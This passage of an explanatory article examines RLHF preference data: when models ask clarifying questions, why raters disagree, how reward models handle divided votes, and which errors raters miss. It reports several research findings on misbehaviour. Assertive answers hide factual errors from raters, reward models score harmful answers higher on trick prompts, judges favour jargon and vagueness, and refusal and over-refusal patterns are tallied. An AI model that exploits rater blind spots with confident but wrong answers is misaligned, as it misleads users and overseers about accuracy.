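| Always asks, trained with double-turn preferences | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Decides whether to ask, trained with double-turn preferences | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Double-turn preferences beat the single-turn reward model by 4 to 5 points, or slightly more for Llama 3. But both systems always ask a clarifying question, and the reward model only chose between questions. The result therefore shows that single-turn labels are a poor guide to which question to ask. It doesn't directly test whether those labels favour answers over questions.

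Deciding *whether* to ask was harder. The Llama 2 system that could either ask or answer directly asked about 56% of the time, but its choices matched the human labels of ambiguity only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices at the same rate. It did somewhat better at answering directly when the question was unambiguous and its answer would be correct, with 61.9% accuracy compared with 55.4% for random choice.

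A trained model simulated the users during training and GPT-4 simulated them in the tests, based on answers that human annotators had recorded earlier. Each simulated user had a precise intent, and its replies were meant to be useful. No human raters took part. They could follow the same procedure, but replying to each question, waiting for the answer and then judging it would make every label slower and more expensive.

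More recent research has also moved away from human labels for this purpose. *When and What to Ask* (2026) describes training a chat model on medical and mathematical questions with information removed or misleading claims added. A judge model scores the final answer and checks which missing points the chat model asked about. The misleading claims give the model useful practice in correcting users whose prompts contain false premises.

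### Models that can recognise ambiguity but rarely ask

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether models fail to ask clarifying questions because they don't notice the ambiguity. They gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of which the dataset labels as ambiguous. In one test, the models had to say whether each question was ambiguous. In another, they had to answer each question, and a separate model checked whether the reply contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

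Most of the models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions, but they almost never asked a clarifying question when answering. The Claude models asked most often, but for at most about 5% of ambiguous questions. Typically, more than 95% of replies contained an answer.

Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them even less likely to respond with a clarifying question, but it raised their average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%.

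The gap between recognising ambiguity and showing it in a response is probably smaller than these numbers suggest. Most of the models also labelled many *unambiguous* questions as ambiguous, and a model that overuses the label will catch most of the real cases without understanding them. GPT-4 had the opposite bias and caught only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous questions. The second test also instructed the models to answer the question directly, which discourages asking for clarification. Su and Cardie blame training that rewards answers raters find useful, but they didn't compare models trained in different ways.

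Their models, which included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5, were also old by May 2026. Some newer models ask too many questions when a test allows it. In *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark that penalises unnecessary turns, K2-Think V2 often identified what the user wanted but scored badly because it took so many turns. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best at balancing success against the penalty for asking, with GPT-4.1 close behind.

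### When a question is worth its cost

Every clarifying question delays the answer and makes the user do some work, which is wasted if the prompt was clear. Lee and colleagues warn that systems which treat any variety in answers as ambiguity will respond to "Where is the Colosseum?" by asking whether the user means the city or the country.

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, treat this as a problem of the value of information. A question is worth the difference between the best result the model can expect after hearing the reply and the best it can expect without asking. A simple version shows how the seriousness of a mistake comes in. Suppose a fraction p of users have the most common reading in mind. A correct answer is worth 1 to them, an answer to the wrong reading does harm L, and having to reply to a question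 costs c. If the model always answers correctly once it knows the reading, then on average

- guessing is worth p − (1 − p)L, and
- asking is worth 1 − c.

Asking is therefore better when (1 − p)(1 + L) > c.

For the football question with p = 0.6 and L = 0, asking is worthwhile if the inconvenience to the user is less than 0.4 of the value of a correct answer. If 95% of users meant soccer, the limit would fall to 0.05, and most people would probably rather have the answer straight away. But suppose someone asks, "How much paracetamol can I give Oscar?" Even if Oscar is a child in 95% of such cases, he might be a cat, and a small dose can kill a cat. If L is 20, the limit rises to 1.05, which is more than the value of a correct answer, so the model should ask.

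The double-turn method in effect sets L to 0 and c to almost 0. It will lead to questions about rare readings that hardly matter, and it cannot treat the question about Oscar as more urgent than the one about football.

Sometimes the model can avoid the choice by answering both readings, as in "Tbilisi if you mean the country, Atlanta if you mean the US state". This takes no extra turn, and a rater can see its benefit immediately. Zhang and colleagues suggest it for prompts with only a few readings. It becomes unwieldy when there are many readings or each needs a long answer. The ambiguous questions in their test set had 3.7 recorded answers on average.

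### Tests with real people

M R and colleagues trained a model to ask better questions without using any preference labels. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between 1 and 15 details from each, and had a language model play a user who knew the full description. The chat model, Qwen3-8B, asked this user questions and then wrote its own description for an image generator. It was rewarded for the share of missing details it recovered. When the simulated user answered every question, training raised this share from 28% to 78% with the same number of questions. Without asking questions, the model recovered about 14% both before and after training, so nearly all the improvement came from the questions.

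The researchers then tested both versions with 76 people over 456 rounds. Participants saw a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. With the trained model they answered an average of 2.81 questions per round, compared with 4.90 for the untrained one, and finished about a minute and a half sooner. The generated images also became more similar to the photograph during the conversation, by 0.016 with the trained model and 0.009 with the untrained one, on a measure where identical images score 1.

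People answered fewer questions from the trained model, but the questions were longer, so people read and wrote more in total. The number of questions therefore doesn't fully measure the burden on the user. The task also involved missing details more than requests with several possible meanings, and participants could see exactly what they were supposed to produce. People who are still working out what they want may find such questions harder to answer.

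Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, found a less obvious drawback. They gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an AI assistant, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and followed their answers. Everyone received one recommendation that met all the stated requirements and two that each violated one requirement. For example, a participant who needed a smart lock installed within a week might say they wanted to install it themselves. The assistant would then recommend a lock they could install themselves but that took two weeks to arrive.

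People who had answered questions were more satisfied with the assistant, rating it 5.3 out of 7 compared with 4.9 among those who hadn't, and felt that it understood them better. But they spent less time reading each recommendation, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81. They accepted more of the correct recommendations unchanged (76% compared with 61%) and more of the faulty ones (52% compared with 39%). They accepted 60% of faulty recommendations when the mistake concerned something the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it concerned something else.

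Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether people became less careful because they were asked questions or because they saw their preferences reflected in the result. Either effect could be a problem if human raters replaced the simulated users in the double-turn method. The simulated users' verdicts depend only on whether the final answer matches the recorded one, but a human rater who has just answered a question might feel understood and approve an answer that contains an error. Paid raters instructed to check facts may be more careful than these participants were. A developer could also have someone who took no part in the conversation judge the final answer.

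## Disagreement between raters

Two people who judge the same pair of answers often choose differently. Suppose ten raters compare answers A and B, and six choose A. A may be better, and the other four may have made a mistake, such as overlooking a wrong date in B. Or the raters may have understood the prompt differently, or they may want different things, with six preferring brevity and four preferring detail. Or some of them may have no settled preference and would choose differently next week.

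How a developer should treat a 6–4 split among ten raters depends on its cause. If the four raters in the minority made a mistake, the developer should go with the majority or check the four raters' work. If people want different things, all ten votes are accurate, and going with the majority discards information about what some users want. The chat model might then do better to ask what the user meant or to cover both possibilities. If the raters have no settled preference, neither the majority nor the 6–4 proportion means much, and the developer should record a tie, leave the pair out or ask a clearer question. But all three cases produce the same ten labels, so the developer can't tell from the votes alone which one applies.

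### How often raters agree

The agreement rate of about 73% among InstructGPT's raters is typical. In the earlier *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters agreed with each other 72% of the time, and the researchers agreed among themselves 73%. *TaP* (2025) reports a rate of nearly 80%, compared with 60% to 75% in earlier work.

These figures are less impressive than they sound, because two people flipping coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, a common correction for chance, is the share of possible agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved. For 73% agreement between two equally likely choices, it is (0.73 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.46.

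High agreement between raters doesn't guarantee accuracy. The AI annotators in *TaP* agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. But in a separate test, *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found that AI annotators matched subject experts only about 64% of the time, compared with about 70% for human annotators.

Combining votes raises agreement. In the research on summaries, single raters agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, while the majority choice of three raters did so 77% of the time. Mistakes or differences in taste among the outvoted raters could explain this rise. Suppose five out of six people prefer summary A in every pair. Two people picked at random then agree 72% of the time, and one person agrees with the majority of three others 78% of the time. These percentages are the same whether the sixth person made a mistake or has different tastes.

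### Ten causes of diverging preferences

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines split votes in two datasets where several people judged each pair of responses, mostly to requests from real users. Its lead author also led the work on double-turn preferences.

In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers, marking one answer as slightly or significantly better, or the two as tied. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer in about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The researchers treated a 1-point difference as a slight preference and a larger one as significant. They also included the pairs with high disagreement that NVIDIA had left out of its public release.

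Preferences were counted as diverging when raters preferred different answers and at least one rater considered their choice significantly better. Preferences diverged for 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who considered it significantly better.

To identify the causes, the researchers studied 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of the researchers then labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset to check whether they applied the categories the same way. A pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

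| Cause | What raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Which valid reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the user already knows | 10% | 10% |
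| Safety | Whether a safety concern justified refusing | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to say that the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to carry out the request at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse or refuse | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False, made-up or broken output | 14% | 24% |

"Task underspecification" here includes ambiguous prompts. For example, the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a kind of database server) received two answers, both reasonable ways to pretend. One was a first-person description of a robust and scalable server, and the other was a command line waiting for input.

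Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and fewer from rater error. The table supports this, but the researchers had to infer the causes from the texts, and they agreed with each other only moderately (kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2). Researchers can miss a false statement as easily as raters can, while a difference in length is obvious, so the shares for errors may be too low. An error in an answer also doesn't mean that a rater made a mistake, since two raters may both notice a wrong date and disagree about how much it matters.

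There is some evidence that more of the labels are mistakes. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined an open reward model trained partly on Anthropic's comparisons. It scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of those pairs. They also had GPT-4 Turbo judge the answers. Its judgement matched the human label on 86% of the pairs where the reward model's scores matched the label both before and after training on Anthropic's data, but on only 34% of the pairs where the scores contradicted the label both times. Those human labels may be wrong, or the two models may share a bias.

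Raters' backgrounds matter too, though perhaps not much. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to score how harmful 150 prompts were. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher scores, and more educated people lower ones. But demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits, while features of the prompts explained 27%.

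### How reward models score divided pairs

When raters are divided between two answers, a reward model should give the answers similar scores, or at least closer scores than when raters agree. Zhang and colleagues tested this with reward models based on Llama 3 8B. They trained some on combined labels, such as the majority's choice, and others on every individual vote, then evaluated them all on 500 new pairs from each dataset.

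The models barely distinguished pairs that divided raters from pairs they agreed on. One version learned from combined labels to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they diverged, and 1.34 when each answer had a rater who significantly preferred it. The difference was smallest, at 0.86, when most raters had called the pair a tie.

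Training the Bradley–Terry model on every vote made it less confident in general, but the gap between its scores still didn't distinguish the pairs that had divided the raters. On MultiPref pairs where raters agreed, its average confidence in the answer it preferred fell from 79% to 67%. On pairs they agreed were ties, it fell from 66% to 58%.

AI judges also often pick a winner when human raters disagree. A language model asked to choose the better answer named a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs where raters disagreed and 73% of those where they agreed. For HelpSteer2, the figures were 57% and 65%. In another test, on underspecified prompts, the judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several readings and 6.9 to clarifying questions. Replacing human raters with this judge would therefore still discourage models from asking for clarification.

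### Majority voting and training on every vote

Suppose 60% of raters take "What is the capital of Georgia?" to mean the country and 40% take it to mean the US state. Each chooses the answer that fits their reading. If the developer trains the reward model on every vote, "Tbilisi" scores about 0.41 higher than "Atlanta", the same gap as in the football example, and the model correctly predicts that 60% of raters will prefer "Tbilisi".

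Majority voting turns these votes into a single label that prefers "Tbilisi". For this label alone, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' scores grows, so training widens the gap until other examples or a deliberate limit stop it. Real data contain many similar prompts with only a few raters each, and the less common reading sometimes wins because of who happened to rate the pair. This limits the gap, but less so as developers add raters. The last column below shows how many times the ideal chat model would answer "Tbilisi" for each "Atlanta", with β = 0.1 and a starting model that gave both answers equally often.

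| Label used in training | Share of labels favouring "Tbilisi" | Gap in scores | "Tbilisi" for each "Atlanta" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every vote | 60% | 0.41 | 58 |
| Majority of 3 raters | 65% | 0.61 | about 450 |
| Majority of 5 raters | 68% | 0.77 | about 2,100 |
| Majority of 25 raters | 85% | 1.71 | about 25 million |

If only the majority vote is kept, paying for more raters makes the reward model more confident even though people are still just as divided on the question. Keeping every vote avoids this, but the chat model still gives the majority's answer nearly every time. To get a different reply, the developer has to notice that the reward model predicts only a 60% chance that a rater will prefer that answer, and reward something else, such as an answer that covers both readings.

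The two main ways to keep every vote are to enter each one as a separate label, or to enter the pair of responses once with the proportion of votes as a "soft" label, as in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025). Gheibi and Ghazizadeh show in *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) that training on randomly sampled votes has the same expected objective as training on soft labels. In their experiments with images, individual votes worked better than soft labels when each image had only a few votes.

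*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when people truly disagree, models should learn the distribution of votes. But according to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), reducing the votes to a single label is still more common. A single label is reasonable when the minority is wrong. If 40% of raters miss a dangerous dose, a reward model that learns the 60–40 split also learns their mistake.

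### Hidden context and the Borda count

A third answer to the question about Georgia could be "Tbilisi if you mean the country, Atlanta if you mean the state". Suppose each rater values the short answer to their own reading at 1, the combined answer at 0.9, and the short answer to the other reading at 0.

| Answer | Average share of votes against the other two | Average value to raters |
|---|---|---|
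| "Tbilisi" | 60% | 0.6 |
| Both capitals | 50% | 0.9 |
| "Atlanta" | 40% | 0.4 |

The combined answer is best on average, yet it loses to "Tbilisi" by 60 votes to 40. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by this average, which they call the Borda count, after a voting rule. The proof assumes unlimited data and that raters compare every pair of answers equally often.

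The problem comes from what they call hidden context, meaning information that affects the raters' choices but that the reward model doesn't receive. Here, the hidden context is how each rater interpreted the prompt. Their example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. RLHF would therefore teach the chatbot to mention the grants less often. This would save most users a small inconvenience but deprive a minority of information they badly need.

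The Borda count gives the same ranking as average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. It can fail when a minority cares much more than the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, since a comparison doesn't show how much the rater cares. But they warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could let a small group with extreme views dominate.

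Raters may also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 40% who read "Georgia" as the state pretended to like the combined answer best, it would win 40% of votes against "Tbilisi" and all votes against "Atlanta". Its Borda count would rise to 70%, ahead of 60% for "Tbilisi", so these raters would get an answer they liked much better. Paid raters who compare a few pairs at a time probably seldom think this way, but organised users of a public voting website might.

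### Reward models that predict a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that a reward model should predict a distribution of scores for each answer, to show how much opinions of it may vary. They tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The text of an answer accounted for 89% of the variation in predicted scores for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. When the researchers mixed the two sets without labelling them, the share fell to 53%, correctly indicating that relevant information was missing.

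The predicted range of scores can also make training more cautious. On prompts designed to trick a chat model into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. This fell to 13% for a version that used a score near the bottom of each answer's predicted range. That version was 66% accurate on helpfulness, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

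Zhang and colleagues later improved the method by training on the full set of votes, including ties and the strength of each preference. Their model predicts a mean and a spread for each answer's score, then uses these to estimate the likely difference between two answers' scores. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the predictions to match the raters' votes.

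The spread distinguishes pairs of answers to which an ordinary reward model gives the same score difference. Suppose the average difference between two answers is 0. If the standard deviation is 0.5, a model that includes the spread predicts that 68% of raters will call a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will call a tie and 46% will have a significant preference, split evenly between the two answers.

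To test whether the models could detect such pairs, the researchers gave them one pair with significantly diverging preferences and one with high agreement. Ordinary Bradley–Terry models identified the divided pair 44% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The new model reached 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and predicted which answer raters preferred as accurately as the ordinary models did. A related model that predicted the distribution of HelpSteer2's scores from 1 to 5 reached 65%.

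This is an improvement but far from reliable. A developer who used it to remove divided pairs would miss many of them and discard many good labels. Work on such models continues in papers such as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), although that paper counts slight and clear preferences as equal votes when preparing the MultiPref data.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

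All these methods assume that each vote expresses a preference. Asking the same person again is the most direct check. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes ten people who repeated comparisons of chatbot answers after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in only 17 of the 29 where they had first called that answer slightly better. The study was small and its task differed from InstructGPT's, but these people agreed with themselves less often than InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other.

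Disagreement also depends on how raters are asked to judge. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people on a graduate course judge 720 of Anthropic's pairs, once by scoring each answer separately and once by choosing between the two. The preference implied by a rater's scores matched the same rater's direct choice only 60% of the time, or 88% if "no preference" counts as compatible with either answer. Few of the pairs that caused strong disagreement in one format also did so in the other, which suggests that the prompt alone doesn't determine whether raters disagree.

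Raters make some judgements more consistently than others. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters used a five-point scale to score how similar two answers were. When they saw a pair again in reverse order, their score never changed by more than one point.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some ratings express no preference at all. They cite survey research from the 1960s in which people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. They looked for similar inconsistency in PRISM, where people scored chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, both of which use 100-point scales. They called a rater inconsistent when the rater's scores for two similar prompts differed by at least 15 points. This happened in 136 of 683 cases in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in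 PluriHarms (36%).

Raters sometimes disagree with their own earlier scores. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

Similar prompts don't always deserve similar scores, because the answers can differ. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent cases in PRISM involved identical answers. In the other 71, the rater may have preferred one answer.

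The cases in PluriHarms all come from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged only three of these pairs equivalent. In one of the other four, the first prompt asks how a school records grades and the second asks what personal details it keeps. The researchers coded 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies" as cases where the rater had correctly given the more harmful prompt a higher score. The three equivalent pairs are a fairer test, and inconsistency was still common there, with 29% of raters' paired scores differing by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

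The paper's best-known results have a similar weakness. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme compared with random groups of prompts scored by the same rater. They classed raters with less variation than the median as more consistent, and these raters' harm scores were on average 13.2 points higher. They conclude that inconsistent raters are more permissive.

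However, Li and colleagues had designed the prompts to range from harmless to clearly harmful. Suppose five prompts about privacy become steadily worse. A rater who scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 has followed the design, but one who gives all five 90 because they concern privacy would count as more consistent and have a higher average. The comparison with random groups corrects for people who use a wide range of scores everywhere, but it still favours raters who judge by topic over those who judge each prompt. The 13.2 points may therefore reflect two styles of rating.

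Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They repeatedly drew samples of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Compared with samples from all raters, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (about 11%) when they sampled only the more consistent half, and for 11 prompts when they sampled only the less consistent half. The reported 18.6% appears to combine these two counts, which add up to 28 of 150, or 18.7%.

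Even 11% would be a large effect in ordinary data, but Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline cases, aiming for 84% of the prompts to fall in the middle of their range, where a small change in scores can reverse a verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether removing inconsistent raters or giving them less weight would produce better reward models. For now, the repeated comparisons and identical answers are better evidence of unsettled preferences than these two figures.

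### When several answers are acceptable

Sometimes a rater has no preference because both answers are fine. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the date of Malaysia's independence. It could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A rater who knows the history might accept both, but would have to mark one as better in a forced choice.

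In one study, 20 Malaysians judged answers to 107 prompts about local issues such as religion, language and work. For each prompt, three of them marked each of three answers as acceptable or not. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were acceptable to a majority. Choosing a single winner for these prompts would discard at least one answer that a majority had approved.

Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had given out the same number of approvals at random, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support, which is close to the actual 79%. The 79% therefore shows that people found most answers acceptable, but not that they agreed on which ones. Their written reasons are better evidence that some of the discarded answers had merit. For example, two of three participants approved an answer that explained the tension between Malay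 as a national language and the habits of private companies, although all three approved a more practical answer.

A developer could ask raters whether each answer is acceptable before asking which is better. A choice between two acceptable answers could then count for less in training than a choice between an acceptable answer and an unacceptable one.

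## Which errors raters notice and how much they count

A mistake affects a rating only if the rater notices it and marks the answer down for it. Neither step depends directly on how much harm the mistake could do.

Suppose a user asks when ibuprofen first went on sale in Britain and how much an adult can take a day without a prescription. The answer misspells the drug once as "ibuprofin", gives the year as 1959 instead of 1969, and puts the daily limit at 4,000 milligrams instead of 1,200. Most raters will see the misspelling, but it harms nobody. The wrong year and the wrong dose look plausible, so a rater will probably find them only by checking. The wrong year matters to hardly anyone, but that dose could cause stomach bleeding or kidney damage.

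An error's average effect on the rating is the share of raters who notice it multiplied by the points they take off. Some invented figures for a five-point scale:

| Error | Raters who notice | Points they take off | Average loss | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ibuprofin" | 90% | 0.2 | 0.18 | None |
| 1959 | 10% | 1 | 0.10 | Almost none |
| 4,000 milligrams | 10% | 2 | 0.20 | Serious |

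Raters who notice the dose error consider it ten times as bad as the misspelling, but so few notice it that the two errors lower the average rating by about the same amount. A reward model trained on these ratings would penalise both errors about equally.

Serious errors in a chat model's advice can harm users. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* mentions a ChatGPT user who was hospitalised with bromism (bromide poisoning) after following advice on eating less salt.

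### Ten types of error

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how much different types of error lower an answer's rating. They took some of these types from an earlier study by Xu and colleagues, in which crowd workers and experts rated models' answers and explained their scores. Hosking and colleagues collected 900 texts that summarised news articles, described products or explained how to do something. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were human-written reference texts.

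One group of crowd raters checked each text for ten types of error:

- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
- acting outside a chatbot's scope, such as offering to make a phone call
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevance
- factual error
- misrepresenting information in the request
- self-contradiction

A different group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score when the other types stayed the same.

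Refusals lowered the score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. The four rarest types of error had no measurable effect. They included harmful content and bad spelling, so the experiment can't show how raters would treat a misspelling such as "ibuprofin".

Factual errors may have had a low weight because raters noticed them and didn't mind much, or because raters missed them. The group that marked errors was told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, while the group that gave overall scores had no such instructions. Refusals are obvious without any checking, and raters agreed more closely about which answers were refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about which contained factual errors (0.64).

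Asking raters to look for errors can change their overall judgement. The group that marked errors gave overall scores afterwards, and those scores were more closely related to almost every type of error than the other group's were. Checking for errors may have led raters to give them more weight. It's also possible that raters who disliked an answer marked more errors in it and scored it lower.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters rightly marked these answers as irrelevant. They also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although neither depends on the prompt and raters had instructions to judge facts regardless of it. The researchers suspect that raters form a quick general impression of an answer, which influences their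 judgement of specific errors.

### Assertive answers

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors raters find. They collected 1,500 answers from models given hidden instructions to be assertive, cautious, simple or complex, or given no such instruction. Crowd raters marked errors as before. The researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

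| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowd raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Crowd raters reported far fewer factual errors than the researchers did, especially in assertive answers. They marked about one assertive answer for every eleven that the researchers would have marked, but more than one cautious answer for every two. Complex language had no clear effect on how many factual errors the crowd reported.

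If crowd raters missed most factual errors, many false answers counted as correct in the earlier regression. Its low weight for factual errors therefore probably understates how harshly raters judge the ones they notice.

The researchers' sample included only about 60 answers for each instruction, so their percentages represent about 12, 14 and 6 answers with factual errors. Those numbers are enough to show that the crowd missed many errors, but not to measure precisely how much tone mattered. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they acknowledge that their checks were not strictly unbiased.

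The instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. Refusals made up 24% of cautious answers, compared with 3.5% of answers given without an instruction, although the table leaves refusals out. A cleaner test would present the same facts in different tones.

Raters' scores for assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, out of a maximum of 1. This doesn't show that an assertive tone raised the quality scores, because good answers may also sound more assertive. That is more likely because raters had to say how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and good answers are usually more persuasive.

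More recent evidence on tone is mixed. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to judge 15 chatbot answers about five health problems. On a seven-point scale, participants trusted inaccurate advice less than accurate advice by about 2 points, while tone made little difference. But they generally found the chatbot confident regardless of how it phrased its answers, so the tones may have been too similar. The researchers, rather than clinicians, decided which advice was accurate, and they didn't vary tone and accuracy independently.

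Participants were better at spotting some errors than others. About 77% disagreed that the wrong advice about heartburn was accurate, compared with 42% for the wrong advice about chest pain, which can be an emergency. But 71% rejected the wrong advice about a child's high fever, so whether participants spotted an error did not simply depend on how dangerous it was.

### Correctness and overall quality in HelpSteer2

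Accuracy seems to count for a great deal in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.943 between scores for correctness and helpfulness, the overall score, compared with 0.853 in the first HelpSteer dataset. The researchers suggest that accuracy became more important in telling answers apart because nearly all the newer ones were coherent.

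But the same raters gave both scores, so a rater who liked an answer's style could have scored it higher for correctness as well as helpfulness, which psychologists call a halo effect. The correctness scale also covered completeness, so an answer that covered only half the question would lose points on both.

NVIDIA's processing of the scores probably raised the correlation too. Each answer in the first dataset had one rater, while HelpSteer2 combined several raters' scores for each answer, which cancels out some individual quirks. NVIDIA also discarded about half of the ratings it collected, including those from raters who often disagreed with others.

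Even after this, two raters' helpfulness scores for the same answer agreed less closely (0.79, where 1 is perfect) than an answer's combined correctness and combined helpfulness scores agreed with each other. Combining scores explains part of the difference, but raters probably also tended to raise or lower their two scores together. A halo effect would cause this, and so would deducting helpfulness points for every suspected mistake.

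Under either explanation, the correctness score reflects only what raters believed. A rater who misses the wrong ibuprofen dose may give the answer full marks for both correctness and helpfulness, which strengthens the correlation. The HelpSteer2 result is therefore compatible with Hosking and colleagues' finding that raters miss many factual errors, even if the errors they do notice count heavily.

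Testing whether actual accuracy affects raters' preferences requires a measure of correctness that doesn't come from the same raters. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes a small test of this kind, in which eight people compared pairs of answers using the relevant source material and a language model scored correctness separately. The raters expressed a preference in 57 of 96 comparisons, and in 41 of those 57 (72%) they chose the answer with the higher correctness score. With so few comparisons, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 82%, and the language model could also have made mistakes.

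Raters' beliefs about accuracy do affect the preference labels. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) found a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in two answers' helpfulness scores and the strength and direction of raters' preference. Raters also chose the second answer they saw slightly more often than the first (41.6% vs. 36.5%). This could be a bias towards the answer they had read most recently, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers.

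Raters for WebGPT, an early OpenAI model that searched the web, scored answers for factual accuracy, coherence and other qualities, sometimes spending half an hour on one comparison. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman told the podcast Talk RL that adding those scores to the training data brought little benefit beyond that of the raters' overall preferences. Overlap between the scores may explain this, since an accuracy score that mostly repeats the overall judgement gives the reward model little new information.

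### Long answers and hedged answers

Schulman worried less about random noise in ratings than about biases that many raters share. His example was that people often prefer longer answers, unless the instructions tell them to reward brevity. Hosking and colleagues found that ratings rose with length until repetition became a problem. In HelpSteer2, however, the correlation between length and helpfulness was only 0.08, so raters don't necessarily prefer longer answers.

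Some newer reward models are biased against long answers instead. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. The researchers lengthened correct answers from an average of 171 words to 477 without changing the solution. Several newer models then chose the correct answer over a wrong one less often. The developers of these models had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and appear to have overcorrected.

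Reward models can exaggerate raters' other preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and AI judges favoured jargon and vague statements more than human raters did.

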